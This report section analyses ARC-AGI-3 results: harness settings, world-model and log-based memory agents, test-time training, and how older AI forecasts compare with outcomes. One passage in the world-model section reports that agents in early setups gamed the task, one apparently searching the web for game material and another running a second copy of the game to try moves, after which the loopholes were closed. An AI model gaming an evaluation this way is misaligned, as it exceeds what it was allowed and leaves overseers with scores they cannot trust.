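OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one action to the next. *Compaction* summarizes a conversation that has grown too long, and the model continues from the summary. On the 25 public games, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. (All ARC-AGI-3 scores in this section are RHAE.) The model also used about a sixth as many output tokens, largely because it no longer interpreted the game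 from scratch on every turn. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so how much each setting contributed is unclear.

In ARC Prize's tests on the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness with reasoning turned off, about twice its score at low reasoning effort. This is possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the provider adapter, which uses both settings, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off. There was presumably no private reasoning to retain, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must explain most of the gain.

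### Which harness makes a fair test

For its official leaderboard, ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal harness, with a short prompt and no tools. It originally argued that the leaderboard should show how models handle problems nobody had prepared them for. *ARC-AGI-3* compares this to testing a person who walks into the testing centre without having heard of the benchmark. ARC Prize also argued that a generally intelligent system would not need outside help designed for the task.

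OpenAI argues that a benchmark score always measures the settings along with the model. It trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and its products use both, so a harness without them tests a situation its users rarely encounter. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, largely accepted this. The Decoder quotes him as saying that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

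Since September, ARC Prize has published scores from both a standard harness and provider adapters. The standard harness shows how models compare when each must choose what to write down, but it disadvantages models trained to rely on features the harness lacks. The provider adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it, so a gap between two adapter scores may come from the memory software instead of the models.

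Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games, but harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 can carry their designers' knowledge. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University produced the result mentioned in the first section, where Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game (a variant of TR87) but stayed at 0% on another (BP35). The model was the same, so the gain on TR87 came from a strategy that people had worked out in advance, which did not help on BP35.

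ARC Prize concludes that a harness's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. The example doesn't quite show this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers worked from. BP35 may also just be harder, since a harness by Sergey Rodionov, described below, scored 100% on TR87 and under 5% on BP35 with two models. The Duke result is good evidence that a harness can supply a missing strategy, but weak evidence about how far such strategies generalise.

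The knowledge in a harness can be as simple as a way of organising observations. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) investigates why a harness designed for ARC-AGI-3 can beat a general one even when both give the agent the same information about the game. The two main structural differences are that the specialised harness sorts observations by level and attempt, and decides when to restart a level.

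### Writing the rules as a program

An agent that can write code can turn its notes into a working copy of the game. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, calls this an *executable world model*. His system, published in May, ran on Codex and worked as follows:

1. The agent makes some moves, and the harness records every action and screen.
2. The agent writes the rules as a Python program. One part works out where the objects are and draws the screen, another changes their positions after each action, and a third makes plans.
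3. A checking program replays all the recorded actions in this model and compares the predicted screens with the real ones.
4. The agent examines any mismatch and corrects the rules.
5. The agent simplifies the program by replacing special cases with general rules.
6. The planner searches inside the program for a series of actions that completes the level.
7. Another program carries out the plan in the real game, one action at a time, and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the predicted one.

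In the orange-square game, the agent's first program might move the square four cells right on every press. The replay would fail at the second press. The agent could fix this by adding a rule that the square never moves right from column 40, or that it never moves into a grey cell. Both rules fit the record, but only the second is likely to work on the next level, which is why the system repeatedly prompts for simpler rules.

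A planner can test moves inside the program without taking any actions in the game. With four keys, there are about a million possible sequences of ten moves, and the planner could check them all this way. But a program that reproduces every past screen can still be wrong about situations the agent has not met.

On the 25 public games, the system scored 58.1% and finished 15 with GPT-5.5, compared with 41.3% and eight finished with the older GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from one attempt per game, and results varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.4 outscored GPT-5.5 on one game, 100% to 57.8%. On another, GPT-5.5 spent 1,586 actions on the first level without completing it. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong model and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives. He suggests having it maintain several competing models, or choose actions that could prove its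 current one wrong.

In earlier versions of the setup, agents also bypassed the exercise. One appears to have looked up material about the game on the web. Another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves, which gave it a perfect world model without having to write one. Rodionov closed these loopholes and discarded the affected results.

### Whether the program is necessary

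The May system combined several ideas, and it was unclear from its score which of them mattered. In July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a simpler agent. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third had to keep simplifying it, and the fourth received templates and checking programs and had to reproduce past screens exactly. All four could run Python at any time. The table shows scores on the public games, with one attempt per game. The GPT-5.6 Sol rows come from a follow-up with an updated harness.

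| Model and reasoning effort | Text notes | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

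Better models and more reasoning made the biggest difference. Switching from GPT-5.4 at high effort to GPT-5.5 at extra high effort raised the text-only agent's score by 38 points. The full set of mechanisms scored 2 to 13 points higher than text notes, but used about two to three times as many tokens. Requiring a program without checking it lowered the score in three of four cases, perhaps because the agent spent effort maintaining the program instead of playing.

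With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text-only agent completed all 183 public levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The agent could still write short scripts when useful, so the result doesn't show that code is unnecessary, but a strong model apparently needs no instructions on when to build a simulator.

With the same model at the same effort, the official harness had scored 13.3% on the public games, and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. The jump to 96.0% can't be due to notes alone, since Rodionov's agent also had files and Python, and was allowed 1,500 actions per level. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public. Rodionov hid the games' names, but the model could have recognised a game from its screens, so these scores do not show how the agent would do on hidden games.

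### What to store and how to search it

Summaries are easy to read, but they can leave out a detail that becomes important 200 actions later. A complete record avoids this but is hard to search. In Learn2Play Bench, which of the two worked better depended on the model.

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this trade-off by keeping everything and letting the agent search it with code. After each action, their harness records the level, the attempt, the agent's plan, the action and the resulting screen in a log file. The log can grow to 320,000 lines, far more than the model could read at once. For example, the agent can search the log for every action that changed the score, or write a program that replays the whole game.

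With a limit of 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% on the public games with the log and 24.0% without it. When it could read the log but not search it or run code, it scored 23.1%, no better than with every tool and no log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. Letting it write and edit files, and so keep its own notes, added only 2.9 points more.

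The log helped most in games where the current screen doesn't show everything that matters. In one, the player controls two blocks in a maze, and later levels add switches. The agent with the log wrote its own simulator without being asked and planned routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without the log averaged 34.2%. In games where the screen shows nearly all the rules, both agents did well.

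The log also made the agent less dependent on its context. When Fox and colleagues set Codex to compact the conversation at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the score stayed about the same with the log but fell without it.

Fox and colleagues had agents play five games of NetHack in a row and kept the log between games. With GPT-5.6, the agents with and without the log did about equally well in their first game. After five games, the best progress in any one game averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. All five games used the same dungeon, so the log may have helped partly by recording where things were. It is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a new dungeon.

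Other leading systems store different things:

- Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues from the previous section, stores a function that predicts the next screen from the current one and an action. The agent tests this function against its past moves and searches it for the shortest plan.
- AVO, from NVIDIA (2026), gives a coding agent persistent memory and tools, which it consults as it plans, acts and evaluates the results. A supervisor watches its overall progress and can step in when it stalls. NVIDIA first used the system to speed up programs for its chips, and changed only the task-specific tools and evaluation for ARC-AGI-3.
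- Frieder's agent, from *No Silver Bullets* (December 2026), stores its conclusions about the rules, so it doesn't have to work them out again from the raw history.

| System | What it stores | Model | Score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodionov's May system | program and full record | GPT-5.5 | 58.1% | public |
| PRO-LONG | complete log | Fable 5 | 94.6% | public |
| Schema | program that predicts screens | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 99.0%, better of two attempts | public |
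| AVO | persistent memory | Opus 5 | 100% | public |
| Frieder's agent | confirmed rules and rejected guesses | Qwen, 176 billion parameters | 75.6% | competition leaderboard |

These scores don't show which kind of memory is best, because the models, action limits and numbers of attempts all differ. Retries alone can raise a score substantially. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with PRO-LONG, but its score rises to 60.1% if only the best of five attempts at each game is counted.

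Fox and colleagues made a closer comparison by cutting off other systems' published runs at 500 actions per game. When the better of two attempts was counted, PRO-LONG scored 82.1% and Schema 84.4%, but PRO-LONG used less than a quarter as many tokens. With GPT-5.5, Rodionov's world-model agent scored 45.1%, about four points more than PRO-LONG, and used 5.8 times as many tokens. An agent with a plain log and good search tools therefore scores nearly as well as one with a purpose-built simulator and uses far fewer tokens, at least on the public games.

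NVIDIA presents AVO's result as a rise from a 30% baseline to 100%. The baseline appears to be the 30.2% reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which was measured on the harder semi-private games. The two scores therefore come from different games as well as different harnesses, so the comparison overstates how much AVO's design added.

Memory has mostly helped agents within a single game or when games repeat. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether memory from earlier, different tasks also helps. It ran Kimi K3.1 Pro in a harness called prime-agent on a stream of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 games, once with memory kept and once with it wiped. The saved material brought no measurable savings on either benchmark. Storing the examples from past tasks helped only when the same tasks came back.

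### GPT-6 Astra's notes and tools

GPT-6 Astra developed a shorthand for the notes it carries forward in ARC-AGI-3. In one game with sliding mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the mechanisms' colours and the other numbers are lengths. In another, it used a single line to record the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

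ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other models, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Claude Opus 5 had also translated games into algebraic notation in July, according to The Decoder. Nobody has tested how much the shorthand contributes to Astra's high scores, for example by making it write its notes in ordinary sentences. Good notes could help cause those scores, or could just be a sign that Astra understood the games.

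ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built a new set of tools for each game, including programs to read the screen, simulate the rules and search for plans. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. Rodionov's May system had essentially the same parts, but it supplied the templates and the checking program in advance. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as measuring the model and its tools together.

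### Changing the weights during the test

Some systems update their weights while solving a task, a method called *test-time training*. They build a small training set from the task itself, briefly train the model on it, and then answer. Grid puzzles suit this method because each one comes with a few solved examples, and a program can create more by rotating or recolouring them.

Test-time training was the breakthrough of ARC Prize's 2024 competition, where it reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 test. The small model that won the 2025 competition also used it and cost about $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. However, large models have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2.

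An unfamiliar game offers less to train on because it has no solved examples. An agent can use its own moves to train a model to predict the next screen, but this training doesn't reveal the goal. The network that won the 2025 preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 was trained in roughly this way during play, but Frieder's agent later scored far higher without any such training. *Continual-ARC* also trains a small model on its tasks, but that model cannot yet play ARC-AGI-3.

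Test-time training is still useful for small open-weight models, which have to run cheaply or offline, on tasks that come with examples and answers. Outside users of the leading closed models can rarely use it because they cannot change the weights. Text and code are also easier to correct than weights. If an agent has noted that grey lines are walls and then finds out that they are not, it can delete the note, whereas a model that has trained on the wrong rule needs new examples to unlearn it.

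## Forecasts compared with results

Researchers have forecast when AI would gain several of the abilities in this report, and some of those dates have passed. Agents beat the human baseline on the standard Atari games years earlier than most AI researchers expected, but the ability to learn such games within minutes took longer to develop than forecast.

### What AI researchers expected from games

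In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Four of these involve learning in an unfamiliar environment:

- **New game:** play a "randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones" at the level of a human novice, after less than 10 minutes of game time. The system may train on other games.
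- **All Atari games:** "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge".
- **Atari in 20 minutes:** beat human novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play, again without game-specific knowledge.
- **Virtual physics:** spend time in a virtual world, for example experimenting with a ball, then write down the differential equations that govern it.

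The researchers had to say when each milestone would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. The forecasts are hard to score because a milestone can be feasible even if no one has attempted it.

A random subset of 33 to 52 people forecast each milestone. The table shows their median answers, which Levermore (2023) collected when he scored the survey. The last column comes from a 2022 repeat of the survey with the same wording, reported in Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

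| Milestone | 10% chance (2016 survey) | 50% chance (2016 survey) | 90% chance (2016 survey) | 50% chance (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New game | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 2032 |
| All Atari games | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 2027 |
| Atari in 20 minutes | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Virtual physics | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | 2027 |

In both 2016 and 2022, the median researcher thought the new-game milestone was ten years away and the 20-minute milestone was five years away. Alexander suspects that people partly choose a number of years that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, whatever the current date. Across all 32 milestones, the median forecast date moved three years later over those six years, so this habit can explain only part of the answers.

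*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast gave all three game milestones at least an even chance within ten years, but put virtual physics 12 years away. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the 2022 and 2023 answers. The new-game forecast moved about 2.4 years closer and the 20-minute one 1.6 years closer, while virtual physics moved 3.5 years further away. The all-Atari forecast barely changed. All these shifts were small enough to be due to chance.

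The dates also depend on how the analyst combines the answers. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for all Atari games was 2026. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves and got 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) took the median parameters of the same curves and got late 2033.

The wording of the question mattered too. Half of the respondents gave a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each year. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) reports that the first group gave the all-Atari milestone a 90% chance within 15 years, but the second gave it only 60% within 20 years. With about 20 people in each group, some of that difference could be chance. Still, an error of two or three years is well within the uncertainty of the method.

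### Whether AI reached the milestones

In March 2020, DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human baseline on all 57 standard Atari games. The median researcher had given this a 10% chance of happening by 2021. Grace thought Agent57 probably met the milestone. For at least 49 of the games, the baseline came from a professional tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Researchers had picked 50 of the 57 games at random from a longer list, so an agent that could play them could probably learn other Atari games.

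*Forecasting AI Progress* also counts the milestone as reached, but Levermore marked it as unmet in February 2023, as did Alexander a few months later. Alexander's table describes the task as beating the best human players, a much higher standard than beating professional testers. The scorers therefore disagreed on whether the forecast was six years too late or still open.

Even if Agent57 did meet the milestone, that is little evidence of how quickly an agent can adapt, because its last game took about a million times as many frames as fit into 20 minutes of play. Levermore and Alexander both judged that no system had met the 20-minute milestone by early 2023, about two years after the median forecast. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, but more slowly at games and robotics.

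The best evidence on the new-game milestone comes from ARC-AGI-3. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra finished nearly every level, usually in fewer actions than the typical person who completed it, which is well above novice level. For small turn-based puzzle games, the median forecast of 2026 therefore looks about right, and the 2022 forecast of 2032 looks much too late. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test fast reactions or finding the way through a large 3D world, either of which a randomly selected computer game might require.

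The forecast for virtual physics is harder to judge. Agents can now write the rules of an unfamiliar game as a program and test the program against what they have seen. This skill is similar to the one the milestone requires, but the games have simple step-by-step rules, while the milestone requires equations for continuous motion.

### Metaculus and Montezuma's Revenge

One of the most popular questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, is when "weakly general AI" will become publicly known. To count, a single system must pass several tests, including the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and a conversation test in which it must pass for a human. It must also learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and visit all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

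At 60 frames per second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. Random network distillation used about 90 times that number, and the pseudo-count agent used more than twice that number but reached only 15 rooms. The Metaculus condition therefore requires an agent to learn from fewer frames than the well-known results on this game used, even though agents beat the human record score long ago.

According to Alexander, the median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, and then rose again. It dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google published its language model PaLM. Alexander points out that PaLM mostly confirmed the known trend that larger models trained with more computing power perform better. ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely changed the forecast.

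The median Metaculus forecast for "weak AGI" was at one point October 18, 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. The Metaculus question was still open after that date. One Manifold trader had bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the Montezuma's Revenge condition and the requirement for a single system.

The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that GPT-3 and Agent57 had already met the question's conditions "in spirit" in 2020. This is too generous, since they were two separate systems and Agent57 needed far more than 100 hours of play. The Montezuma's Revenge condition has also become a worse test of learning in unfamiliar environments, because the game is famous and a language model may have read how to get through its rooms.

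A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes of play. About 60 people have made forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2025 | August 2024 to October 2026 |
| May 2025 | January 2026 | March 2025 to May 2027 |
| November 2025 | April 2026 | April 2025 to June 2027 |

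The median moved back nine months in less than a year. In all three rows, at least a quarter of the forecast's probability was on dates that had already passed. Some users had probably not updated their forecasts for a long time, so this median is a poor guide to what informed people believed.

Forecasters did better on an older and easier question. *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017) collected forecasts until August 2018, and the final estimate was June 2019. Random network distillation beat the average human slightly earlier, in late 2018.

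### ARC Prize's expectation about efficiency

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI would keep needing more actions than people. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency in September 2026 contradicted this. ARC Prize still thinks the expectation holds for systems that search by brute force. But it found that leading models may get nowhere in a game they have not understood, and usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules. This makes sense for deterministic games, where an agent that knows the rules can plan the whole solution without further experiments.

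ARC Prize's expectation is hard to score as a forecast because it had no probability or date attached. It is still informative because the organisation had designed its scoring around action efficiency and tested the games on hundreds of people.

### Extending METR's time-horizon trend

In March 2025, METR reported that AI agents' 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The most recent models suggested a doubling time closer to four months. To extend such a trend, a forecaster starts from a measured horizon h₀ and calculates

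horizon after t months = h₀ × 2^(t / d)

where d is the doubling time in months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. With a seven-month doubling time, the best model should have reached about 4 hours in February 2026 and 11 hours in December. With a four-month doubling time, it should have reached about 6.5 hours in February and 37 hours in December.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached the slower trend's forecast for December, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Its confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours, so the estimate is consistent with the faster trend's February forecast of 6.5 hours but not with the slower trend's 4 hours. The original tasks cannot show whether the faster trend held until December, because they do not measure such long horizons reliably.

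A common objection to such extrapolations is that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real ones, which often have vague goals and slow feedback. How much this matters depends on why agents do worse on real work. If messy tasks only reduce an agent's horizon to one eighth, progress on real work would lag by three doublings, which is 12 months at the faster rate or 21 months at the slower one. But if agents lack some skill that benchmark tasks never require, such as working out what the goal should be, the trend can't be used to predict when they will manage real work.

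The results from 2026 partly fit both forecasts. Models kept improving quickly on METR's checkable tasks but did worse on work that required judgment, and three leading models all lost money when they ran real businesses.

### Why benchmark scores are hard to predict

Anyone who extended the ARC-AGI-3 scores from March and May, which were both close to zero, would have missed the steep rise that followed.

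The scoring is part of the reason, because it can turn steady improvement on single levels into a sudden jump in the overall score. Forecasters could do better by tracking how often models solve individual levels, since that rate starts to rise much earlier.

Changes to the test can affect scores as much as changes to the model. GPT-6 Astra's best score in September was 37 points higher with the new provider adapter than with the standard harness, so a spring forecast could have been nearly exact or far off, depending on which score it was compared with.

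Forecasts for other benchmarks have had mixed results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the top score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets could be harder.

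### Forecasts for 2027 and later

Most current long-range forecasts are about AI that can do nearly everything people can, which would include learning in unfamiliar environments, and they differ by decades. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a median forecast of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence in a post cited by the research group Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued that it will take several decades. In the AI Futures Project's survey, the median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

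The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave much later dates, which depended heavily on the question. The combined forecast for when machines could work better and more cheaply than people was 2047 for every *task* but 2116 for every *occupation*. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the two questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The researchers also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

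These answers are three years old, and opinions have probably changed since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

Accurate predictions of benchmark scores do not show whose long-range forecast to trust. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's results about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to rapid automation of research and other work. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores is therefore only weak evidence for Lifland's view over Erdil's. If agents succeeded at long projects with loosely defined goals and rare feedback, that would be stronger evidence.
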